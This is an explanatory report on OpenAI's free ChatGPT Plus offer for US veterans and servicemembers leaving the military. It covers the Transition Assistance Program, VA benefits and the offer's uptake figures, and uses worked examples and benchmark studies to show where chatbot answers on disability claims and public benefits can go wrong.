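# OpenAI's effort to get US veterans to use ChatGPT

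## What Americans face when they leave the military

Since November 2025, OpenAI has offered a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version of its chatbot, to Americans who will leave the military within 12 months or left it within the past 12. More than 20,000 people had redeemed the offer by November 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers* (2026). At the end of that month, Graham (2026) reported in *OpenAI seeks to grow ChatGPT use among veterans* that the company wanted the chatbot to become a resource for veterans' benefits, new careers and the move to civilian life. Federal agencies already help with all of these through teaching, advice or funding. How much a chatbot can add depends on what that help covers and where it is inadequate.

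About 200,000 people leave the US armed forces each year. *Military Transition Assistance Program (TAP)* (Kamarck, 2024), a briefing for Congress, gives a slightly higher figure, which includes reservists coming off active duty, and puts the whole veteran population at about 18 million. More than 80% of people who enter active service leave before they qualify for a military pension, which normally takes 20 years. The military intends this because it wants a young force. Many service members joined straight from high school or college and have never looked for a full-time civilian job. Even those who retire after 20 years may have little experience writing a resume or interviewing for a job.

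### The Transition Assistance Program

The government prepares people to leave the military mainly through the Transition Assistance Program (TAP), a course with individual counselling. Congress first authorised a transition programme in the defence act for fiscal 1991, when the end of the Cold War was shrinking the forces and many people had to change careers. TAP is now mandatory for most people with at least 180 continuous days on active duty, and spouses may attend parts of it. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, leads the programme. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides veterans' health care and benefits, teaches one day of it, and the Department of Labor teaches another. The Departments of Education and Homeland Security, the Small Business Administration and the Office of Personnel Management have smaller roles.

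The Department of Defense's *Transition Assistance Program Overview* lists these parts:

| Part | Timing or length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Initial counselling | At least 365 days before leaving | Self-assessment and a written transition plan |
| Pre-separation counselling | At least 365 days before leaving | Benefits, entitlements and other resources |
| Defense Department day | One day | Managing the transition, matching military job codes to civilian occupations, personal finance |
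| VA day | One day | VA benefits and how to apply for them |
| Labor Department day | One day | Employment |
| Elective track | Two days | Employment, vocational training, education or starting a business |
| Capstone | At least 90 days before leaving | A commander or deputy checks the plan and the person's readiness for a career |

The classes take five days in total, which a servicemember can spread over the final year or complete in one week. People who are retiring can start two years before they leave, according to My Air Force Benefits' *VA Benefits and Services*.

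VA's one-day course has to cover health care, disability compensation, education, housing and more. People who cannot attend or want to review the material can take it online. My Air Force Benefits' *Level up your transition with a free VA Benefits and Services course* (2026) reports that more than 3,100 people enrolled in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, and that almost 96% of participants expected to apply what they had learned. The second figure measures satisfaction and doesn't show whether anyone obtained a benefit sooner or avoided a mistake.

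The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined whether people get this preparation in time. *Servicemembers Transitioning to Civilian Life* (2022) used records for active-duty members who left between April 2021 and March 2022. More than 90% had taken part in TAP's counselling pathways. The rules generally require people to start more than a year before they leave, but 70% had not. Some of them had broken no rule, since the requirement does not apply to unexpected separations. TAP also sorts people into tiers by how ready they are to leave, and nearly a quarter of those who needed the most support did not attend the two-day track required for them.

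Attendance has improved since then, but many servicemembers still start late, and some of the least prepared still miss the class. According to the Department of Defense's own figures, in a January 2025 report to Congress that GAO cites in its updates, 83% of the least prepared attended in 2023, up from 76%. The share of servicemembers who started on time rose from 25% to 52%.

As servicemembers leave TAP, the department is supposed to connect certain at-risk people, person to person, with an agency such as VA, in what it calls a warm handover. GAO's *Helping Service Members Transition Back to Civilian Life* found that more than 4,300 at-risk people did not get one between April 2021 and March 2023, and that the department had not assessed whether the handovers help.

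TAP is due to change soon. In September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Accelerating Access to Veterans’ Benefits and Employment Opportunities* (2026), that gives the three main departments 180 days to update the programme, which puts the deadline around March 2027. One aim, as MOAA's *How a New Executive Order Would Help Veterans Leaving Uniform* explains, is to connect people with specific, open jobs in fields related to their skills. (MOAA is the Military Officers Association of America.)

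### The main benefits and the terms behind them

Disability compensation is a monthly, tax-free payment for an injury or illness linked to service. VA provides health care mainly through its own hospitals and clinics, and a veteran's priority depends on factors such as disability and income. The GI Bill pays for college or job training; its main current version, the Post-9/11 GI Bill, also provides a housing allowance and generally lasts up to 36 months. VA home loans come from private lenders, but VA guarantees part of the loan, so many buyers need no down payment. Veteran Readiness and Employment offers counselling, training and job-search help to veterans whose service-connected disabilities make it harder to work.

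Applying for any of these usually requires the DD-214, the discharge document that records a person's service, training and type of discharge. An honourable discharge meets the discharge requirement for all of these benefits, while a dishonourable one generally rules them out. Records can be slow to reach VA. The September 2026 order would give VA continuous access to military records. In a statement quoted by MOAA, VA secretary Doug Collins said this would eliminate weeks of waiting.

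A disability claim is a request to VA for monthly payments for a condition linked to military service. VA first decides whether service caused the condition or made it worse, a finding called service connection. It then assigns a disability rating, a percentage in steps of ten, which sets the payment. When a veteran has ratings for separate conditions, VA applies each further rating to the part of the person that the earlier ones left unimpaired, rather than adding the ratings together. For example, a veteran with ratings of 50% and 30% has 50% remaining after the first. The second rating adds 30% of that remainder, or 15%, for a total of 65%, which VA rounds to 70%.

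Military disability retirement is easy to confuse with VA compensation because both use percentage ratings. It applies to people whom the military discharges for medical reasons, and the military retirement fund pays for it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), people with a permanent, stable disability rated at 30% or more may qualify, while those rated below 30% may receive a severance payment. VA compensation provides monthly payments starting at a 10% rating. An answer that confused the two could lead a veteran with a 20% rating to believe there was nothing to apply for.

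### How hard the transition is

OpenAI's *Free ChatGPT for transitioning U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (2025), which announced the free year, says that nearly half of post-9/11 veterans found their adjustment to civilian life difficult, but it names no survey. The figure probably comes from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, in which 48% of post-9/11 veterans called their readjustment difficult (32% somewhat and 16% very). Pew surveyed 1,284 veterans of all eras in May and June 2019 and released the results that September, according to Military Times' *Younger veterans more likely to struggle after leaving the military* (2019). An older Pew study fits less well because its figure was 44%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Many Veterans of Post-9/11 Wars Face Difficulties Returning Home* (2012).

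If the 2019 survey is the source, the statistic was six years old when OpenAI used it. It describes people who left the military over nearly two decades, many after deployments to Iraq or Afghanistan, and someone leaving in 2026 may have a different experience.

The figure also applies only to that generation. Only 21% of veterans from before 9/11 reported difficulty, and about one in four of all veterans did. Combat probably accounts for part of the difference. Among veterans with combat experience, 46% found readjustment difficult, compared with 18% of those without it, and the share rose to 66% among those who said they had suffered from post-traumatic stress. Memory may also play a part, since many of the older veterans were judging a change that happened decades earlier.

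Pew also found that in the first few years after leaving the military, 35% of all veterans had trouble paying their bills, 28% received unemployment benefits, and 16% had trouble getting medical care for themselves or their families. Among post-9/11 veterans, 23% frequently struggled with the lack of structure in civilian life, compared with 6% of earlier veterans. *Mission Incomplete*, from the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), a large membership organisation, also describes injury and illness, changes in identity, the loss of a support network and the need for new training. A GAO study cited in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI offers US veterans free year of its ChatGPT Plus service* put the suicide rate in the first year after separation at about 2.5 times that of the active-duty population. Clearer explanations of paperwork could plausibly help with a late benefit or a medical appointment, but it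 is much less clear how they would help someone who misses the structure of military life.

In the survey, 52% of veterans said the military had prepared them well for the transition, and 45% said it had not. The shares were similar for people who served before and after 9/11, although Congress has expanded TAP several times since the early 1990s. This gives no sign that the additional courses left people feeling readier, but it is weak evidence about the programme because the two groups entered different labour markets and probably expected different things.

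### Where the federal money goes

RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the government's transition programmes in 2024. It found that they represent about $13 billion of federal spending and that few of them aim to help veterans translate their skills to fit civilian jobs, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI offers year of free ChatGPT to service members, veterans*.

Most of that money pays for education. In fiscal 2019, four programmes received $13.5 billion of the $14.3 billion total, according to a summary of the review by the American Legion Department of California, part of a national veterans' organisation. The four were the Post-9/11 GI Bill, Veteran Readiness and Employment, the Defense Department's Tuition Assistance, and educational assistance for survivors and dependants. Some of this money does not go to people leaving the military, since Tuition Assistance supports people who are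 still serving and the last programme supports family members. TAP, which is meant for everyone who leaves, received $140 million, about 1% of the total, or roughly $700 for each person leaving. The per-person figure is only a rough guide because, as Kamarck notes, the armed services do not consistently list TAP in their budget requests.

A degree can lead to civilian work, so the emphasis on education is not necessarily a mistake. Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's board, cited the GI Bill to reporters as an example of the country successfully helping veterans translate their skills. RAND's narrower point is that few programmes help veterans who want a job now and have to explain to an employer what their military post involved. TAP has a module that matches military job codes to civilian occupations, but it shares one eight-hour day with two other subjects. SkillBridge, a Defense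 Department programme, lets people work or train with a civilian employer for up to 180 days before they leave the military. GAO reported that about 12,000 people took part in the first half of fiscal 2024. Roughly 100,000 people would have left the military in that period.

### What a chatbot does with a question

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model generates answers from patterns it learned in training. Without web search, it does not consult VA pages or rulebooks, so its answers may be out of date. For example, a model whose training data ended before September 2026 contains nothing about that month's executive order. With web search, ChatGPT retrieves pages and uses their text in its answer, usually with links. This helps with recent changes, but the answer still depends on which pages the search returned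 and how accurately the model restates them. In both cases, the answer can include a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, such as a rule or court case that does not exist. Hallucinations read as fluently as correct answers, and someone who first saw the term "service connection" last week may be unable to tell them apart without checking the official source.

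## What OpenAI offers veterans and how many have taken it up

OpenAI opened its offer on 10 November 2025, the day before Veterans Day. It covers people within 12 months before or after the end of their active duty, and military retirees qualify on the same terms as other veterans. The free year of ChatGPT Plus would otherwise have cost $240 at the launch price of $20 a month. Anyone can use a basic version of ChatGPT for free, so the subscription is worth only what Plus adds to that version. FedScoop described this as faster responses and priority access to new features. Military.com's *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Plus Free for Veterans* (2025) also mentioned memory, which lets the chatbot carry details from one conversation to the next. That could save someone applying for many jobs from describing the same service record each time.

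In the launch post, OpenAI suggested using the subscription to write resumes, practise for interviews, understand benefits and forms, and plan for housing, education, relocation and finances. It stressed that people could do this at any hour, without an appointment.

The free year of ChatGPT Plus starts on the day a person redeems it, and nobody can redeem it twice, according to OpenAI's terms, *ChatGPT Plus for Service Members, Veterans & Retirees*. A servicemember who redeems it on the first possible day will use up the whole year before leaving the military, while someone who waits until the last possible day will have Plus until two years after leaving. OpenAI makes no exception for people whose leaving date changes after they redeem. It also forbids subscribers to share the free year with family, so a spouse who attends TAP classes cannot use it.

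### The example chats and other training material

Subscribers also get material prepared by veterans who work at OpenAI. The largest item is a collection called "100 chats for veterans". Each chat is a ready-made request that the user taps and completes by filling in any blanks, such as a job title or a city. Some chats need documents from the user. In one, ChatGPT looks for transferable skills in the user's military job code, evaluation reports and training records. Others need current information from the web, such as job postings in a given city.

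Most of the 100 are about finding a job or settling into one. They include a mock interview by voice, a salary negotiation in which ChatGPT plays the hiring manager, and a list of military habits that don't suit an office, such as arriving 15 minutes early. Nine mention a VA benefit or facility. One of these compares the GI Bill with Veteran Readiness and Employment, and another works out the steps to a VA home loan. None mentions a disability claim or deals with emotional distress.

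OpenAI's veterans wrote the questions, but ChatGPT generates a new answer each time, so a reply about the GI Bill can contain the same kinds of errors as a reply to a question the user wrote. The collection mainly helps people who don't know what to ask.

In the introductory video on OpenAI Academy, the company's online training site, Army veteran David Sperry tells his story and works through examples. The site's *Veterans* collection has grown since the launch and now includes workshop recordings, a career-change guide that Laura Keenan posted in July 2026, and a set of career materials for NPower, a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs.

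The Academy also promotes AI Ready Veteran, a nonprofit in Jacksonville, Florida, that builds its own tools on OpenAI's technology. It offers five custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up in advance for a particular task (Hudson, *AI Ready Veteran*, 2025). They cover leaving the military, job searches, starting a business, education and family life, and they work by asking the user questions. The resume tool, for example, asks which military roles a person held and then describes them in civilian language. Active-duty personnel, veterans and their families can all register for free, including many who don't qualify for OpenAI's free year. Hudson gives no figures for how many people use the tools or how those people fare.

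### Where the idea came from

Two OpenAI employees who had served in the military, Vikki Lampton and Troy Peterson, pressed the company to make the offer. Lampton told reporters that she had relied heavily on ChatGPT to organise her thoughts, then began mentoring other veterans leaving the military. She showed them how to put their experience into civilian terms, make sense of paperwork, prepare for interviews and explore business ideas. She was struck by how quickly they learned and "how much more confident they felt", she said in remarks reported by FedScoop. Peterson said that veterans have skills but often lack the tools to explain them.

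Lampton's account is the closest thing to a trial before the launch. It covers people who had an experienced user beside them who knew both the military and the software and could presumably spot a poor answer. Most people who redeem the offer get a video and a list of questions instead. Confidence is also hard to interpret as a result, because a fluent wrong answer can raise it as easily as a correct one.

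Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security partnerships in OpenAI's government business, presented the offer mainly as help with finding work. She told reporters that nearly 70% of veterans call employment their biggest challenge. SheerID, the company OpenAI hired to check eligibility, repeated the figure in its announcement without giving a source.

The day after the launch, Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's board, argued in *Why AI matters for every veteran* that the most effective step now was to give veterans access to ChatGPT and similar tools (Nakasone, 2025). He compared the present with the years after the Second World War, when the GI Bill sent so many veterans to college that they made up nearly half of all students by 1947. He also cited MIT and Stanford research in which AI tools raised productivity by 15%, and by more than 30% among workers newer to their field.

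The comparison with the GI Bill is weak, because the GI Bill paid for years of teaching that led to a qualification employers recognised, while people with a ChatGPT subscription have to teach themselves and get no certificate. The productivity research is relevant to veterans who have already started a job, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot helps them get one. Nakasone's more modest claim that technology can supplement TAP, which Nextgov/FCW reported from the press call, is easier to defend.

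### No part for VA or the Pentagon at launch

OpenAI, not VA or the Defense Department, ran the promotion, and people had to find it and register themselves. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company looked forward to partnering with both departments as it rolled out the offer.

The Pentagon has since become a customer for a separate product, a special version of ChatGPT. In September 2026, it was adding this version to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military work, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The veterans' offer applies only to personal accounts.

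OpenAI had already given educators and students free or discounted versions of its products, and Axios' *OpenAI offers free ChatGPT Plus to help veterans* (2025) noted that Anthropic, Perplexity and other AI companies had made similar offers. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce run training programs for veterans in AI, cybersecurity and cloud computing. People leaving the military therefore have several ways to get AI tools or training, so low take-up of OpenAI's offer would not necessarily mean few of them use AI.

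### The change from SheerID to ID.me

At launch, SheerID checked each applicant's military status against outside records and distributed codes for the free year. In its announcement, SheerID assured OpenAI that only the intended veterans could redeem the offer.

In *Assistance Needed*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a user called Mohamed wrote that his free year had disappeared without warning a month or two after he signed up, and that the offer's web page no longer worked. Another forum member raised the case with OpenAI and posted its reply. OpenAI said a review had found accounts where the promotion "may have been applied outside of the program's eligibility requirements", and that it had automatically cancelled those subscriptions. It had also paused the offer while it updated the programme, and people who believed they qualified could apply again once it reopened.

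The reply did not include the number of cancelled accounts. OpenAI may have removed some people who qualified, since it invited them to reapply.

By November 2026, OpenAI was using ID.me, another company that verifies identities online, and thanked it in that month's post. The review probably led to the change, but this is an inference, because OpenAI's reply on the forum named neither company.

Under the current terms, redeeming works as follows:

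1. The person signs in to a personal ChatGPT account and opens the offer's page.
2. They sign in to ID.me, or create an account there, and complete its military check.
3. They allow ID.me to share the result with OpenAI.
4. If ID.me does not supply the date on which their service ended, ChatGPT asks them to enter it.
5. Once ChatGPT confirms that the date falls within the 365-day limit, they accept the offer.

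At the fourth step, ID.me may confirm that someone served without confirming when they left. OpenAI then relies on the date the person gives, and the terms mention no further check.

Someone who already pays for Plus through a mobile app store must let that subscription end before redeeming the free year. Someone who pays through the website should keep their subscription, because OpenAI applies the free year to it directly. An ID.me identity works with only one ChatGPT account at a time, and nobody can move a redeemed year to another account. Cancelling early may end access immediately, but a subscriber who doesn't cancel will start paying when the year ends.

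When OpenAI switched to ID.me to verify eligibility, its terms still limited the offer to people within 12 months before or after leaving the military. A veteran who left 18 months ago doesn't qualify.

### The first year's figures

In its post of 11 November 2026, which gave the figure of more than 20,000 redemptions, OpenAI also reported that OpenAI Academy and its partners had held more than a dozen training sessions for nearly 1,000 members of the military community, with seven more planned before the end of 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says 20,000 Veterans and Transitioning Servicemembers Have Claimed a Free Year* (2026) listed the partners and some of the events:

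| Partner or place | Activity | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Forge | A series of six events, now complete | Not given |
| NPower | Workshops, with further events scheduled in St. Louis, Dallas and San Antonio | Not given |
| AI Collective Hampton Roads | Workshops | Not given |
| American Legion | Three sessions at its national convention in Louisville, Kentucky | More than 80 |
| Reston, Virginia | One workshop for veterans and active-duty servicemembers | Nearly 100 |
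| Wounded Warrior Project and Veterans Forge | An event scheduled in Nashville | Not given |

In its post, OpenAI mentions Wounded Warrior Project, a charity for veterans injured since 9/11, only as a partner in the Nashville event, which was scheduled for three days later. OpenAI also planned a 30-minute online session on 17 November.

A thousand people over 13 or more sessions is an average of fewer than 80 per session. Even if everyone who attended had redeemed the offer and nobody came twice, they would make up only about 5% of the 20,000 people who redeemed it. The true share is probably lower, because the "military community" can include relatives and veterans who left long ago, and many of those at the American Legion sessions may have been out of the military too long to qualify. At least 19 in 20 people who redeemed the offer therefore got only the software and whatever they chose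 to read or watch on their own.

### What share of eligible people redeemed the offer

About 200,000 people leave the military each year, so it is tempting to say that one in ten took up the offer. But the offer covers two years of each person's life, and far more than 200,000 people qualified at some point between November 2025 and November 2026. They fall into three yearly groups:

| When they left or expect to leave | People | Time eligible during the offer's first year |
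|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 200,000 | About six months on average |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 200,000 | The whole year |
| November 2026 to November 2027 | 200,000 | About six months on average |

Together they number about 600,000, and 20,000 is just over 3% of that. Many had little time to redeem the offer. Someone who left the military in mid-November 2024 had only days, and someone due to leave in October 2027 had only just qualified, though they can still redeem it. Dividing instead by the number of people eligible at any one moment, about 400,000, allows for this and gives 5%.

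The 10% figure is useful as a projection. If 20,000 people redeem the offer and 200,000 leave the military every year, about a tenth of each year's leavers will eventually have redeemed it. But the first year may be a poor guide to later ones. A backlog of 400,000 people qualified on the day it began, which would have raised the total, but few people had heard of the offer and OpenAI suspended it for a time, which would have lowered it.

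These percentages are based on the assumptions that people leave the military at a steady rate and that everyone who redeemed the offer was entitled to it. Another assumption is that everyone who leaves is eligible for the full two years, although someone discharged at short notice may not know a year ahead that they will leave. OpenAI has not said whether the 20,000 includes the accounts it cancelled. If it does, the true shares are lower.

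By any of these measures, most eligible people did not take the free year. The figures don't show why. Some may never have heard of it, and others may have found the basic version good enough or preferred another company's chatbot.

### OpenAI's plans for wider use

At the end of November 2026, Graham reported that OpenAI was aiming for wider use of ChatGPT. Benefits are a larger part of that aim than of the 100 chats. They also matter to a much larger group of people, because questions about VA health care or a disability rating can arise decades after someone leaves the military.

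Only about 1% of US veterans qualify for the free year at any time, because about 200,000 of the roughly 18 million left the military within the past 12 months. The other people who qualify are still serving. If many more veterans start using ChatGPT under those limits, nearly all of them will have to use the basic version or pay.

Despite OpenAI's hope of working with VA, the department has no visible role in the offer. Newsroom America listed nonprofits, community groups and ID.me as partners, but no federal agency. Under the offer's terms, VA does not check eligibility or review what ChatGPT tells veterans about VA benefits.

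### Redeeming, using and benefiting

In the heading of its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that 20,000 veterans "are using" ChatGPT to build what comes next. In the text, it wrote that more than 20,000 transitioning servicemembers and veterans had redeemed a free year. The heading overstates what the company counted, because some of these people are still in the military and a person can redeem the year but barely use ChatGPT. The first free years were also expiring that week.

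The number also doesn't show how many veterans use ChatGPT in total, since it leaves out those who use the basic version, pay for Plus themselves or have access through an employer. To measure use, OpenAI would have to report how many of the people who redeemed the offer were still active after one, six and twelve months, and what kinds of tasks they used ChatGPT for. OpenAI could presumably count this because it runs the service, but it chose to publicise redemptions and attendance at training.

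It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT helped anyone. The post includes accounts from three satisfied veterans, but OpenAI chose them, and they don't show how the other 20,000 fared. In his article, Nakasone credits VET TEC, a VA programme that paid for technology training, with helping more than 20,000 veterans train for jobs in software, cybersecurity and IT. Almost the same number redeemed OpenAI's offer, but the VET TEC figure counts people who trained for a specific kind of work. It doesn't show how many of them found jobs.

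Comparing people who redeemed the offer with people who did not would be misleading, because those who seek out a free subscription a year before leaving the military are probably better organised than average and might have found work sooner anyway. A fairer test would give access to a randomly chosen half of the people in some TAP classes, then record over the next year how long everyone took to find work, what they earned and whether they received the benefits they qualified for. Because the other half could still use the basic version of ChatGPT, the test would measure only what Plus and the training materials add.

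## Explaining benefits: what a chatbot can get right and wrong

In its launch post, OpenAI promised veterans "straightforward explanations of benefits, forms and paperwork". Such an explanation can state a general rule, apply the rule to one veteran's facts, or advise the veteran what to do. General rules are usually on VA's website, where anyone can check them. Applying a rule requires facts that only the veteran or VA may have, and good advice also requires judging how VA will respond. ChatGPT is therefore more likely to be wrong when it gives advice than when it states a rule, and the veteran may not discover the mistake until VA's next decision arrives months later.

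For most benefits, the deadline for challenging a VA decision is one year from the date on the decision letter, but VA's *Decision reviews FAQs* warns that some benefits have shorter limits. The limit is 60 days when two people seek a benefit that only one can receive, which VA calls a contested claim. A veteran who doesn't tell the chatbot that someone else wants the same benefit could get a correct statement of the general rule and miss the real deadline by ten months. Whether to challenge the decision at all is harder to answer because it depends on what evidence VA has already seen.

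### What ChatGPT adds to VA's own help

VA already has an online calculator for combined ratings and a phone line open on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time. It also has an online questionnaire that shows veterans what options they have for challenging a disability decision.

ChatGPT is available at night and on weekends, and people don't need to know VA's vocabulary to use it. Someone can write that an old knee injury got worse in the Army, learn that VA calls this aggravation, and then ask for a simpler explanation. When ChatGPT searches the web, its links also make general rules easy to check.

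Some veterans may also prefer to ask a chatbot their first question. Derek Debus, an attorney who handles disability cases, told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that most veterans are reluctant to apply for benefits at first because they feel embarrassed or undeserving.

VA's calculator and questionnaire have one advantage over ChatGPT, which is that the same inputs always produce the same result.

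### From filing to the decision letter

A disability claim goes through these steps:

1. The veteran files the claim. VA pays from an "effective date", which VA sets when the veteran starts the online form, even if they submit it later. Someone who files another way can first notify VA that they intend to file, which may secure an earlier date.
2. VA collects evidence, such as medical records and test results. According to VA, the veteran has to act only if it writes to ask for more information.
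3. If VA needs a medical examination to decide the claim, it schedules one. Veterans often call this a C&P exam, short for compensation and pension, and VA tells them not to miss it.
4. VA decides whether the condition has a service connection. If so, it sets a disability rating, and in either case it sends a decision letter.

The average wait fell from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three months by May 2026, The War Horse reported.

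A chatbot can describe these steps accurately and still give costly advice. A veteran who follows advice to gather all their records before starting may lose months of payments, because starting the online form would have set an earlier effective date. John Cordle, a Navy veteran in The War Horse's report, has received $1,400 more a month since his rating rose from 40% to 80%. For an increase of that size, a six-month delay in the effective date would cost a veteran $8,400.

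### Three ways to challenge a decision

A veteran who disagrees with the decision can file a supplemental claim, request a higher-level review or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where a judge reviews the case. VA's *Choosing a decision review option* gives these conditions and target times:

| Route | When it fits | Deadline | VA's target for the average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim | The veteran has new and relevant evidence, or the law has changed | None | 125 days |
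| Higher-level review | VA made an error with the evidence it already had | One year | 125 days |
| Board appeal, direct review | The veteran wants a judge to review the existing evidence | One year | 365 days |
| Board appeal, evidence submission | The veteran wants to give the judge new evidence | One year | 550 days |
| Board appeal, hearing | The veteran wants to speak to the judge | One year | 730 days |

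The 125-day targets do not apply to health care benefits. In a contested claim, a Board appeal is the only route.

A higher-level reviewer can uphold the decision or change it. If the reviewer finds that VA failed to help the veteran get all the evidence, which VA calls a duty-to-assist error, VA gathers the missing evidence and decides again. The veteran can ask for one phone call with the reviewer to point out mistakes, although VA's *Higher-Level Reviews* warns that this may slow the decision and suggests a written statement instead. The veteran can't request a second higher-level review of the same issue straight after the first, but can go to the Board or file a supplemental claim.

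Supplemental claims have no deadline. But filing one within a year of the decision helps to protect the effective date and any back pay, according to VetraFi, a website about veterans' benefits. A veteran who learns only that there is no deadline, and files after 14 months, may get the right rating but lose the earlier payments.

### Worked example: combined ratings

VA combines ratings of 50% and 30% into 70%, while plain addition gives 80%. A veteran who expects 80% may budget for money they will not receive, or waste months challenging a correct decision.

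In practice, VA looks up each combination in a table of whole numbers, starting with the highest rating, and rounds to the nearest ten only at the end. VA's *About disability ratings* contains the table, which gives these results:

| Ratings | Combined value | Final rating | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30% | 65 | 70% | 80% |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 69 | 70% | 90% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 72 | 70% | 100% |
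| 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 75 | 80% | 110% |

Current AI models can easily do this arithmetic, but they need to follow VA's method exactly. For the four ratings in the last row, a precise calculation gives 74.8%, which rounds to 70%. The correct rating is 80%, because VA's table, which has only whole numbers, gives 75, and VA rounds that up.

Even if a chatbot's arithmetic is correct, its total will also be wrong if the veteran enters the wrong figure. A veteran might enter 20%, for example, for a condition that was 10% disabling when they joined the military and is 20% disabling now, but VA bases the payment only on the 10 points that service added.

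Giving advice is even harder. Suppose a veteran with ratings of 50% and 30% asks whether to file for a minor condition that would probably get 10%. As the second row of the table shows, the final rating would stay at 70%, so filing seems pointless. But if another condition later gets 20%, the extra 10% will bring the final rating to 80% instead of 70%. ChatGPT could calculate the current rating correctly and still give advice that costs the veteran money years later.

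### Worked example: a denial letter

Suppose VA denies a claim for a back condition because its examiner found no link to military service, and the veteran pastes the letter into ChatGPT. ChatGPT can explain what service connection means and point out that VA accepted the diagnosis but not the link. It can work out the last day for requesting a higher-level review and describe the other ways to challenge the decision. Everything it needs for this is in the letter or on VA's website.

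What it cannot know is what the claims file contains. This is VA's full record of the case, and the best route depends on it. Imagine that a military clinic treated the veteran's back and wrote a note about it:

- If the note is in the file and the examiner overlooked it, a higher-level review fits, because VA already has the evidence.
- If VA never had the note, the veteran should file a supplemental claim and include it, because a higher-level reviewer cannot consider new evidence.
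- If the veteran told VA about the note and VA failed to get it, a higher-level reviewer may find a duty-to-assist error and order VA to collect it.

Three veterans in these situations could receive identical letters. A veteran who needed a supplemental claim but requested a higher-level review would wait about four months for a reviewer to look at the same evidence, then about four more for the supplemental claim.

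VA's decision may also be wrong in ways that aren't apparent from the letter. The War Horse reported that VA had processed about 84% of claims entirely correctly over three months, according to VA's own checks. If a letter is based on a mistake, an accurate summary of the letter will repeat the mistake.

Giving ChatGPT the claims file as well would help, but a file can run to thousands of pages, and the file won't show whether a doctor would now support a link between the condition and military service.

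Woods and Woods, a law firm that represents veterans, tried a similar test with a published Board decision. ChatGPT recommended stronger evidence of "secondary aggravation", meaning that a service-connected condition made another condition worse. The firm objected that nobody could tell from the decision alone whether medical evidence would support this theory, and that a supplemental claim might not be the best option.

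The firm sells the alternative to ChatGPT. It tested only one decision, did not name the version it used, and did not show that the advice was wrong. Its point about medical evidence is still sound, because the same gap exists for any letter. Its point about the route is weaker, because VA lists only two options after a Board decision: a supplemental claim with new evidence or an appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

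Woods and Woods thinks ChatGPT is better suited to low-stakes questions, such as "What is the VA rating for my condition?" But VA bases the rating on how severe the condition is, so without medical details, ChatGPT can only list the possible ratings.

### Tests on food assistance

No published study appears to have scored current AI models on questions about VA benefits. The closest evidence is about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food assistance programme, which also has complicated eligibility rules.

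Chatbots from a few years ago often got even general rules wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, asked five models, including one then behind ChatGPT, about voting with a disability. StateScoop's *Chatbots spew conflicting, misleading, ‘egregiously’ wrong info on voting with disabilities* reports that the nonprofit concluded that a quarter of the answers could discourage or prevent people from voting. In one, ChatGPT wrongly wrote that Louisiana had no electronic absentee ballots.

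Models have improved a great deal since then. Guarino, in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, tested about 45 models on whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP, and found that newer models did much better. The question is hard because the rule varies by state. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*, noted that all applicants in Texas face an asset limit, while most in California do not.

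The largest test with published scores is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which has 459 SNAP scenarios and marking schemes that policy experts checked. The company tested each model on its own, with web search, in a conversation of several turns, and with both:

| Test condition | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.6% | 31.5% | 26.9% |
| Web search | 40.6% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
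| Conversation | 60.9% | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Both | 68.1% | 62.9% | 64.1% |

All three models improved much more with conversation than with web search, probably because their follow-up questions brought out missing facts. Someone who types a single question and acts on the first reply misses most of that improvement.

The best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, and Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model was good enough to trust with SNAP guidance. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models because scores had levelled off, so the latest models may score higher.

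These scores are only a rough guide to how well chatbots would explain VA benefits. VA's rules are the same in every state, which removes one source of error. But disability claims depend on medical evidence, which is harder to judge than a bank balance. A fair assessment would also compare chatbots with the people who help applicants now. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs in social services* that caseworkers often have to guide clients through a dozen or more complex programmes.

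### A correct reason can still lead to bad advice

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested whether AI explanations of a denial helped applicants work out what to change. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. Google's Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that acted on it would have reduced its assets, reapplied and been denied again.

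Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that could check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three sets covered SNAP, public housing and student aid, and the other four governed access to computer systems. Twenty models were given the rules and explained denials. When a denial had more than one reason, the strongest commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and small open models passed 23% to 70%. With four or more separate reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

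The models did much worse when Arunkumar tested the specific changes they proposed. He asked 13 of them, mostly small, to explain the denial directly to the applicant. Making exactly the changes in the explanation led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. On the original test, one of the larger open models passed 97% of the time with the policy text and 58% without it, which is a reason for veterans to turn on web search or paste in the relevant VA page.

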